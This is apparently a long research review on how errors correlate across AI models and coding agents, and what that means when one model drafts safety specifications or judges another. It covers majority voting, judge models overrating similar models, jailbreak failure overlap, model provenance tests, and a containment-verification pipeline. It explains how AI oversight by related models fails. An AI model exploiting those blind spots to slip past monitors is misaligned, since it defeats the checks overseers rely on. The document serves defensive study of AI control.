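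An ambiguity caused errors in some programs written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested an angle by testing its complement, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the limited-precision comparison. Four students had made almost the same mistake with cosines.

### Does a different agent help?

Ron and colleagues checked whether failures overlapped less between programs from different agent systems than between programs from the same one. They could compare only pairs in which both programs failed at least once, because the correlation is otherwise undefined.

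| | Pairs | Identical failures | No positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |

Changing the agent system helped somewhat, but more than half of the cross-agent pairs still failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language gave a similar figure, 81 of 146 pairs.

These percentages deserve less weight than the number of pairs suggests. Nearly all the identical pairs come from the same 16 programs, so the table mostly shows which agents made the circle mistake. A different problem might have produced very different figures. Each combination of model, harness and language produced only one program, so the experiment cannot show how much a single model varies between attempts. One of the five harnesses, OpenCode, ran both Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma models, so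 agent systems don't correspond exactly to model families.

The agents also differed widely, which the averages don't show. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex had any failures, while every other system produced some faulty programs. On this problem, a company whose agent made the circle mistake would have gained a lot by having Codex check it, but perhaps nothing by choosing another outside agent.

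### What a majority vote removes

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three from their 48 programs and took the majority result on each input. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

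Almost all of this gain came from outvoting mistakes that the other members of a group did not share. The worst program alone accounts for more than half of the average number of failures per program, and two correct partners are enough to outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the circle mistake, which contributed about 157 failures to the average program and still contributed about 131 to the average group of three. A group fails on those 419 inputs if it includes two or more of the 18 programs that failed on them, as 31% of all groups do. Voting removed nearly all the other failures, which averaged about 230 per program.

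Voting helped the students' programs more than the agents' programs. Knight and Leveson report in their reply that the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one student program to 0.00004 for a group of three. That is roughly a seventeenfold improvement, compared with threefold for the agents. The students made more mistakes, but the mistakes were spread more widely, so a majority was more often right.

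A drafter and an agent let harm through only if both fail, so they are closer to what Bishop calls a fail-safe pair than to a group that votes. In a fail-safe pair, the system falls back on a safe action whenever its two programs disagree. Among the agents' 48 programs, about 14% of pairs consist of two programs that fail on the 419 inputs, while 31% of groups of three have a faulty majority. With the same imperfect authors, a company therefore gets more protection from requiring two to agree than from a vote among three. The drawback is that the system stops whenever either one is wrong, and an agent whose specification wrongly forbids harmless actions will stop often.

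Two programs that tend to err in opposite directions can be safer together than two whose errors are independent. Bishop describes a study of faults in programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system, in which some pairs of faults coincided far more often than expected by chance and others far less. In the pairs that coincided less, one program's error always produced a 1 where the answer should have been 0, and the other's always produced a 0 where it should have been 1, so both could never be wrong on the same input. A drafter that forbids whatever it is unsure about has a similar bias, so its mistakes would mostly block harmless actions and would seldom coincide with the agent's harmful mistakes.

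### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification with one dominant mistake cannot show what is typical. Nogueira and colleagues asked 12 models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three kinds of prompt and five attempts for each combination. They left out problems that most programs solved or that most got badly wrong, since neither kind is informative about overlap, and discarded the 41% of programs that failed some basic tests.

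To compare two programs, they counted the tests that both failed, subtracted the number expected by chance, and divided the result by the standard deviation expected by chance. Both chance figures are based on each program's own number of failures, so two weak programs do not appear related merely because both fail often. Suppose two programs each fail 5 of 20 tests. By chance, they would share 1.25 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.86. If they share three, their score is about 2. The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

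On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of significant pairs to about 72%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike under difficult conditions. But the score also rises with the number of tests, and each problem had roughly ten ordinary tests and 21 edge cases. Two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests and about 4.5 on 21, so the larger number of tests could account for much of the increase.

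There is better evidence that coming from the same model matters more on edge cases. Pairs of programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models on ordinary tests. The gap was 0.78 on edge cases, and the extra tests probably don't explain all of the increase. Specifications are most needed in unusual situations, so a drafter from the agent's own family may be a poorer safeguard than its performance on ordinary cases suggests.

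Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible benefit of voting a group achieves. They calculated how far a majority vote would improve on the average member if failures were independent, and then what fraction of that improvement actually occurred. A value of 1 means that voting did as well as independence allows, and 0 means that it achieved nothing. The results for groups of three were:

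| What varied | Same for all three programs | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the largest difference, and each of the 12 models gained more from being grouped with other models than with more copies of itself. Mixed groups still captured less than half of the possible benefit. Groups of five did no better, and when all five programs came from one model, the share captured fell to 0.24.

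Changing the prompt hardly helped, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional or creative solutions. A company is therefore unlikely to get an independent drafter by telling a copy of its agent to think differently. A prompt that supplies new information, such as records of past accidents, might help more, but Nogueira and colleagues did not test that.

Some pairs of models were much more useful than others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap, with a score of 0.80, and groups built from them achieved 59% of the possible benefit. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 also come from different companies, but their score was 2.40, higher than the average for all pairs. The stronger models in this study tended to have more distinctive failures, though researchers disagree about whether this is true of language models in general.

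No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which it passed the basic tests, and the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. A weaker program can outvote a stronger one that is right. A drafter cannot harm the agent's work in quite this way, but the result is a reason to measure how well a capable drafter performs before replacing it with a more distantly related and less capable one.

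Overlapping failures are only a rough guide to shared misunderstandings. Nogueira and colleagues manually reviewed about 650 faulty programs. For one problem about whether regions of a grid are connected, most of the 34 programs that failed made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Yet the 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. In an earlier, smaller example from Knight and Leveson, two students forgot the same 180-degree case, which caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in the other. Two models that fail on different tests may therefore still share a misconception, which could lead them to make the same error on cases the tests did not cover.

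Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, and stronger models would solve many more of these problems. They argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because each has a precise statement and one correct behaviour, so if programs lack diversity there, they are unlikely to show it in messier work. This is plausible for mistakes caused by difficulty, but vague tasks can also make mistakes more varied, because people who have to guess may guess differently.

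### When the specification is the source of the mistake

The reactor-protection programs that Bishop describes are an example of such scattering. Three teams of experienced programmers, in England, Norway and Finland, wrote them with good quality control. When the researchers compared the finished programs, they found that every remaining fault came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five affected only one program each, because the teams had interpreted the requirements differently, and two affected a pair of programs.

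Bishop found that specifications were the major source of shared faults in most of the early experiments. In a German study of reactor software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing, 10 came from the specification, so testing had removed most of the programmers' own errors but few of the specification's. Avizienis (1990) accepts in *Software Fault Tolerance* that this limits his method, because an omission or inconsistency in the common specification can lead otherwise independent teams toward related faults.

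One remedy is to vary the specification too. In 1983 John Kelly and Avizienis gave programmers three versions of the same requirements, written in the formal language OBJ, a semi-formal design language and English. The programmers wrote 18 programs. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, single programs failed on an average of 27% of the 100 test inputs, and groups of three on 20%. The gain is small, though the inputs may have been unusually difficult, and nobody tested whether the failures were independent. Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults.

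The experiment is closer to the drafting problem than the others are, but it has a serious weakness for this purpose. Knight and Leveson point out that one person wrote all three specifications, so their independence was "syntactic only". If the author forgot a case, it would be missing in all three languages. Asking one model to write a specification in English and then in a formal language has the same limitation. The second version may expose vague wording, but it probably won't add a case the model never considered.

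Ramamoorthy and colleagues used two specifications written independently in a formal language, and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote a program. Knight and Leveson report that this revealed faults in the specifications in time to repair them. Bishop is cautious about making diverse specifications routine, because their effect on shared faults is uncertain and they may not be equivalent, but he thinks relatively formal notation reduced omissions and ambiguities.

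None of these experiments measured how often a drafter and a constrained system miss the same case. The students and coding agents who got the circle and angle conditions wrong were given those conditions, and a reference program showed which answers were right. A drafter has to think of the conditions itself. The results are therefore better evidence about cases that two models both misjudge than about cases that neither considers. The overlap in unconsidered cases could be larger, because no shared text prompts either model to think of them. It could also be smaller, because listing dangers may lead the drafter to consider cases that the agent overlooks while working on a task.

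Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to keep software teams separate. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. An information barrier between a company's drafter and its agent creates the same difficulty. It stops the drafter from copying the agent's assumptions, but it also keeps the drafter from learning how the agent behaves and which harms the specification needs to prevent.

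## Measuring shared errors across language models

Keeping a drafter and an agent apart does not remove assumptions that both models learned in training. To find out how common these shared assumptions are, researchers give many models the same questions and compare their answers. These surveys cover many more models than the programming experiments did, but they resemble drafting less, because most use multiple-choice tests, in which someone has already thought of the possible answers.

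### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three sets of model answers. Two came from leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. One, from the company Hugging Face, has 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. The other, from Stanford University's Helm, has 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. In the third set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

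Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, the models agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and the models agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random choice.

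Random choice is too low a baseline for how often two models agree when both are wrong, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two models both rule out the same two implausible options on a four-option Helm question, only one wrong option remains, so they must agree whenever both are wrong. This could happen even if they had no training in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the right one.

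They also ran a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement if the others stay the same.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both err, for two otherwise unrelated models of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Added if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
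| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On Hugging Face, sharing both a company and an architecture raises agreement from about 40% to 54%. Unrelated models already exceed the agreement expected from random choice by nearly twice that much. Much of the overlap must therefore come from something other than the developer or the architecture, such as shared training text or tempting answer options. The survey cannot separate these causes because it had no information about training data. The figure for architecture is also hard to interpret, since many open models are fine-tuned copies of a popular base model and share its weights as well as its design.

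Sharing a company made no statistically significant difference on the résumés. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two models correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme values. Sharing a family also made no detectable difference to how similar two models' errors were.

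*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. These figures probably overstate the shared bias, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under this definition, an event that nobody could have expected produces a similar error in every forecaster, and two forecasters who put every event at 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

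### Adjusting for chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also counts the questions models get right. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree exactly as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Positive scores, up to a maximum of 1, mean they agree more often, and negative scores mean they agree less often.

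Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. CAPA assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, so they would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, or about 1.3% of all questions. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the two models agree on 75% of the questions, their CAPA score is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

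The full measure, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its first choice. If one model gives A 51% and B 49%, and the other does the reverse, comparing only their first choices would count as complete disagreement. CAPA puts their agreement at about 50%, the chance that they would match if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities.

A CAPA score doesn't measure how often two models make the same mistake. In the example, the two models could both be right on 75% of the questions and never choose the same wrong option, or they could both be right on 67.5% and choose the same wrong option on another 7.5%, which is more than five times the chance rate. They would score 0.28 in either case. A company should worry much more about the second case, because harm gets through when the draft permits what the agent does. It would need to count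 identical wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did, as well as calculate the score.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues tested nine such judges on 39 models. The models answered exam questions in their own words, and each judge decided whether the answers were right without seeing the official ones. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects ability, since a weak model is both less like a good judge and more often wrong. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was statistically significant for all of them.

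One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was correct 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

Shared errors can produce this pattern even if the judge has no preference for its relatives. Kim and colleagues showed how by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, and gives no credit for a right answer when its own answer is wrong. Similarly, a drafter that treats overwriting a file as harmless would permit it even if it had no preference for the agent. Determining whether models also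 favour their relatives deliberately would need different evidence.

### Do stronger models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues found in their regression that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group, so that distillation within a company would not distort the result. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores, and question difficulty explained little of this. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, did not clearly make models more diverse.

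If this trend holds, a company with a very capable agent will struggle to find an equally capable drafter that makes different mistakes. But Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse in code, where the stronger models had more distinctive failures.

The results may conflict partly because the studies compared different pairs of models. Goel and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models. Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with all the others, most of which were weaker, and their score is lower when the two models differ in strength. Suppose two programs are run on ten tests. If both fail the same five, they score 3. If one fails five and the other fails only one of those five, they score 1, even though the weaker program also fails the only test the better one fails. The pair with the least overlap, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, fits this explanation, since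 about 80% of GPT-OSS's programs were completely correct, compared with about 45% of Gemini's. The pair with a score of 2.40 consisted of two weak models.

The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate the trend. Stronger models rule out more of the implausible options, so their remaining errors fall on the same plausible wrong answer. A program can go wrong in many more ways, and a model writing one doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers.

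Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key lists the wrong answer to a question, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of the questions in a four-option test. The table shows what a survey would then find for two independent models.

| True accuracy of each model | Same answer when the test marks both wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
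| 60% | 36% | 0.02 |
| 85% | 60% | 0.12 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.35 |

As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors are mistakes in the test. This probably explains little of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because many of the models they tested were right only about half the time, and the effect is small at that accuracy. It could explain more of the Helm result, where accuracy was higher. A similar survey of today's best models would need a test with very few mistakes to show anything.

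Stronger models may also really be converging. Their developers may train them on much of the same text, and on text that rival models wrote. Excluding pairs of models from the same developer does not rule this out.

Even if stronger models' errors are more alike, a strong drafter may still be the better choice. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used the 20 models to rank applicants. Employers hired the best-qualified applicants when each used one of the newest models, although these models' errors overlapped more than those of models picked at random. The newest models' higher accuracy more than made up for the loss of diversity. A company choosing a drafter faces the same trade-off, and none of these surveys shows which choice is better for a particular agent.

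### Open-ended writing

Listing the ways an agent could do harm is more like brainstorming than taking a test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 requests, each with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and compared them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts with the same embedding have a similarity of 1.

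The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from a single model were more alike, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Some models used the same wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues could not establish why, but suggested that developers might share data sources or train on text from one another's models.

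Much of the similarity in these figures comes from the request itself. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, because both answers are short texts about time. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

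Neither study reports a matched set of human answers, but Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett (2025) that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river, though people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. The rarer comparisons came mostly from answers that listed several metaphors instead of giving one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. If drafters behave similarly, a company that asks for a long list of possible harms would find more of the unusual ones than a company that asks for the most important rule. Asking for originality helped less. It made the most common idea less dominant but did not significantly increase the number of different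 ideas.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether comparing how two models write can predict their shared errors. For 38 recent models, they measured how similar the models' open-ended writing was and how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. To account for tempting options, they estimated how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other 36 models. Their overlap score, like CAPA, is 0 when two models share errors as often as expected by chance.

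Similarity of meaning between two models' writing barely predicted their overlap, which averaged 0.141 among the most similar pairs and 0.139 among the least similar. A cruder measure, based on file compression, predicted it better. Compression software shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts that share many patterns compress better together than separately. On this measure, overlap fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which was still above chance. The relationship is modest, but the results suggest that a company shouldn't judge how independent two models are by whether their draft specifications seem to express the same ideas.

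Whether models are becoming more alike depends on how their answers are compared. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026. The distance between the families' answers shrank by 10% when they compared embeddings of whole answers, but grew by 9.6% when they matched the answers sentence by sentence. The sentence-level comparison agreed better with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing. It is also more relevant to specifications, where two drafts on the same subject can differ by one essential clause.

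### Pretraining or post-training?

Surveys of finished models cannot show which stage of training made them alike. In 2026 several groups examined the stages separately.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked three base models from different organisations to complete metaphors after an opening in the style of a helpful assistant. Base models have been through pretraining but not post-training. The table gives the most common comparison for each topic and its share of 100 answers.

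| Base model | Time | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | river, 87% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| OLMo 3 | thief, 85% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 | thief, 76% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

Before any training on human preferences, all three models already favoured a shadow to represent doubt and a bridge to represent language. Pretraining alone can therefore lead separately built models to favour the same images.

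Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on about 1,000 examples and tested whether adding one new metaphor per topic would change which comparisons it used most. If the new metaphor used a comparison that was already common in the model's output, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%. If the comparison was implausible, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not use it. For time, they had to repeat the implausible example five to seven times before it appeared in the model's output. This suggests that fine-tuning a drafter on a single example of an unfamiliar harm may not be enough to make it list that harm later. But the experiment covered only metaphors on five topics, and an unfamiliar harm may be easier to learn than a strange metaphor.

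Post-training also affects how similar models' answers are. Qiu and colleagues compared two series of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which start from different base models. The average embedding distance between their answers was 0.252 after fine-tuning on example conversations, 0.172 after training on preferences, and 0.164 after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. The same institute developed both series, so similar training recipes may explain some of this convergence. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) examines variety within single models and finds that the effect of post-training differs greatly between recipes. On its measure of uniform answers, one Qwen3 model scored 28.5% and a Mistral model 1.0%.

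The most controlled experiment separates the effect of shared data from that of shared weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models and compared which harmful requests each failed to refuse. The failure patterns correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs on different data.

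Sharing a pretraining run thus mattered much more than sharing data. A drafter fine-tuned from the agent's base model may make almost the same mistakes of this kind as the agent. A second pretraining run on the same text would give most of the extra independence that entirely new text would. This may not hold for large models or for other kinds of mistake. All 150 models had similar post-training, and some requests are hard for any model to refuse, so the correlation of 0.779 doesn't measure the effect of shared data.

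*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's argument to pretraining to explain mathematically why shared weights matter. Suppose half of all pretraining runs produce a base model whose fine-tuned versions misjudge a certain situation 20% of the time, and the other half produce one whose versions never misjudge it. A drafter and an agent from separate runs would both misjudge it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1, since the average error rate is 10%). If they came from the same run, both would misjudge it 2% of the time, the average of 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and zero. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally cannot fix a blind spot in the shared base model.

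### Relatives under other names

A buyer often cannot tell whether two models share a base. Many developers publish their models' weights, and another company can fine-tune them and sell the result under its own name. Distillation is even harder to detect, because the student model has its own weights.

Kim and colleagues found an unexplained case on the Helm leaderboard, where Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, or about 22%. They gave the same wrong answer to all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models. Common descent would explain such a result, but so might an error in the leaderboard's records.

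When both models' weights are available, a statistical test can look for common descent directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the order of units within a neural network layer is arbitrary. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, does not change the network's behavior. Because each network starts from random weights, chance decides which unit takes on which role, so unit 5 in one network should be no more like unit 5 in an unrelated network than like its unit 900. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 5 still resembles unit 5 of the original.

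In the simplest version of the test, a researcher shuffles the units of one model many times and measures how well each shuffled version matches the other model. If the two models are unrelated, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of matching better than all of 99 shuffled ones. Zhu and colleagues applied faster tests based on the same idea to 21 models with the same architecture, and found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One of the related models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as much as its base model's original training. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

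A company could try to hide a model's origin by shuffling its units before releasing it. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test, which first matches up units that respond to text in similar ways. The test does not give an exact probability, but it is robust to shuffling and works across architectures. They also used it to identify which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

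These tests use a narrower definition of independence than drafting requires. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. If a company's drafter and agent pass the test, the company can rule out shared weights, which made the most difference in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, but the two may still have learned from the same teacher model.

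Most leading models are available only through their developers' services, so outsiders cannot examine their weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that use a model's output to check whether it was trained independently of another developer's model. That developer needs its own training data to run them and, in some versions, a lot of text from the other model. A customer comparing two closed models does not have the training data, but can give both models a long list of questions and count how often they make the same mistake. This would also detect errors that a student model learned from its teacher. A match as close as the one between text-unicorn and Palmyra would be a good reason to ask both companies where their models came from.

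## Experiments with models that write specifications

A questionnaire can show how often two models give the same wrong answer, but not what rules either would write. It also cannot detect mistakes that spread without shared training, as when a model copies a mistake from the work it is supposed to constrain. In several experiments from 2026, models wrote formal specifications or software tests for faulty code, and some of these treated the fault as correct behaviour.

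### Specifications for faulty programs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models programming-contest problems in English, each with a human-written attempt at a solution in C. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro. Of the 1,403 programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers, but the models received no indication of which were correct. For each program, a model wrote a specification in ACSL, a formal language for stating what a C program must do. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

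A faithful specification describes what the problem requires, so a faulty program should fail it. If a faulty program passes, the specification is either weak (too loose to exclude the fault) or misled (it describes what the faulty code does instead of what the problem requires). Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the last one. The table shows what each kind of specification might require of this program, and how common each kind was among the three models' 2,709 attempts on faulty programs.

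| Kind of specification | Example of what it requires | Does the faulty program pass? | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The result is in the list and no number in the list is larger | No | 25% |
| Wrong | The result is the smallest number in the list | No | 14% |
| Misled | The result is the last number in the list | Yes | 4% |
| Weak | The result is some number in the list | Yes | 3% |
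| Unclassified | Too complex or too slow to check | Either | 18% |
| Invalid | Not valid ACSL | Not tested | 36% |

Only about a quarter of the attempts produced a faithful specification, and this share differed little among the three models. GPT-5.5 wrote valid ACSL far more often than the others, but its share of faithful specifications was 26%. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have improved these results.

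Of the 185 specifications that faulty programs passed, 111 were misled and 74 were weak. These counts are approximate because Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically, by running each on up to 40 test cases. The method is especially awkward for misled specifications because it relies on finding test runs that violate the specification, and a program that provably meets a specification should violate it only on inputs that the specification rules out in advance. Human analysts labelled a sample of 150 specifications and agreed only moderately with the automatic labels, though they found slightly more misled specifications than the automatic method did.

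Only 7% of attempts were false passes, but the verifier rarely proved anything, and even correct programs passed only 18% of the time. Among programs without branches or loops, where proofs are easiest, 60% of the correct programs and 28% of the faulty ones passed. Better proof tools could therefore make false passes more common unless the specifications also improve.

Part of the difficulty is the formal language. Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, which has a model reason about a program step by step in ordinary English. With it, GPT-5.5 accepted 88% of correct programs and only 6% of faulty ones. So the model could often detect faulty programs, even though it seldom wrote a formal specification that exposed the fault.

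Because people wrote all of these programs, the study shows that a drafter can adopt a mistake from an author with whom it shares no training. It does not test whether a drafter does worse with code written by a related model.

### Tests that approve the bug

Studies of software tests show more clearly how this copying works. A unit test is like a very small specification because it gives an input and the required result. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 pieces of real Java code, each with a faulty and a corrected version. One compares two strings of text, and its faulty version reports that "abc" differs from "abc" if the program stores the two in different formats. A model that saw the faulty version wrote a test requiring the two to differ.

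Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if the faulty code passes it and the corrected code fails it. Earlier researchers counted every test that faulty code passes, which greatly overstates the problem, because the corrected code also passes more than 90% of those tests. The table gives averages for 11 models, two of which Zhao and colleagues tested with and without extended reasoning. The same model wrote the descriptions from the faulty code and then wrote the tests.

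| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Tests that caught the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Faulty code and a description of its purpose | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Description only | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Description only, written after a search for bugs | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Corrected code | 0.5% | 8.5% |

Adding a description beside the faulty code hardly helped. Telling the model to look for bugs first also hardly helped if it could still see the code while writing the tests. Removing the code did help, even though the same model had read and described it before writing the tests. A company can therefore reduce copying from the code without using a different model to write the tests.

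A more capable model may copy more of the code's errors into the tests it writes. The models that caught the most bugs when they saw corrected code also tended to write the most misguided tests when they saw faulty code. They were probably better at working out what the code did, and assumed that was what it was meant to do.

Descriptions can also repeat the mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro retained the bug in 48 of its 318 descriptions, and half of those led to at least one misguided test, compared with 7% of the others. Hiding the code therefore protects a drafter only if the other information it receives doesn't contain the mistake.

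In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faults from code written by five models, choosing the hardest fault to expose for each task. For about a third of these faults, model-written test suites included an input that made the program give a wrong result. But they detected only 1–2% of the faults, because the tests accepted the wrong result. When a model instead worked out the expected results from the task description, without seeing the code, detection improved by only 6.6% on average, although in the best case it rose from 1% to nearly 29%. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) likewise found that tests detect fewer faults if a model writes them after faulty code than if it writes them independently.

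These results suggest that a drafter can think of a dangerous situation and still fail to guard against it. A drafter that reads the logs of the coding agent from the earlier example would see the agent emptying files, but it might treat this as part of the agent's normal work and write a specification that allows it.

### An information barrier

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, remove the code at the stage where copying would do the most damage. The code they verify belongs to an agent framework, the ordinary software that receives an AI agent's chosen actions and carries them out. Their example is a small framework called PocketFlow. The safety policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. Claude models write the formal version of the policy and the proof in Dafny, a programming language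 with a built-in verifier. The work proceeds in this order:

1. A model reads the framework's code and writes an interface contract, which lists the kinds of action the framework accepts.
2. A model receives only this contract and a fixed template for safety properties. It writes the property that the framework must satisfy, without access to the code.
3. The pipeline locks the property. A later step sees the code and builds a formal model of the framework, but it cannot weaken the property.
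4. Three automatic checks, or gates, test the result before Dafny attempts the final proof. If something fails, a model may repair the proof but not the property.

The barrier in step 2 is meant to prevent tautological specifications, which only restate the code, so the code satisfies them whatever it does. The gates test for other defects.

| Gate | What it does | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
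| Resolution | Checks that Dafny can read the files and that their data types are consistent | Malformed specifications |
| Vacuity | Strips the proof of nearly all its content and requires verification to fail | Specifications so empty that they need no real proof |
| Discrimination | Adds a plausible modelling error to the proof file and requires verification to fail | Specifications that cannot tell a faithful model from a faulty one |

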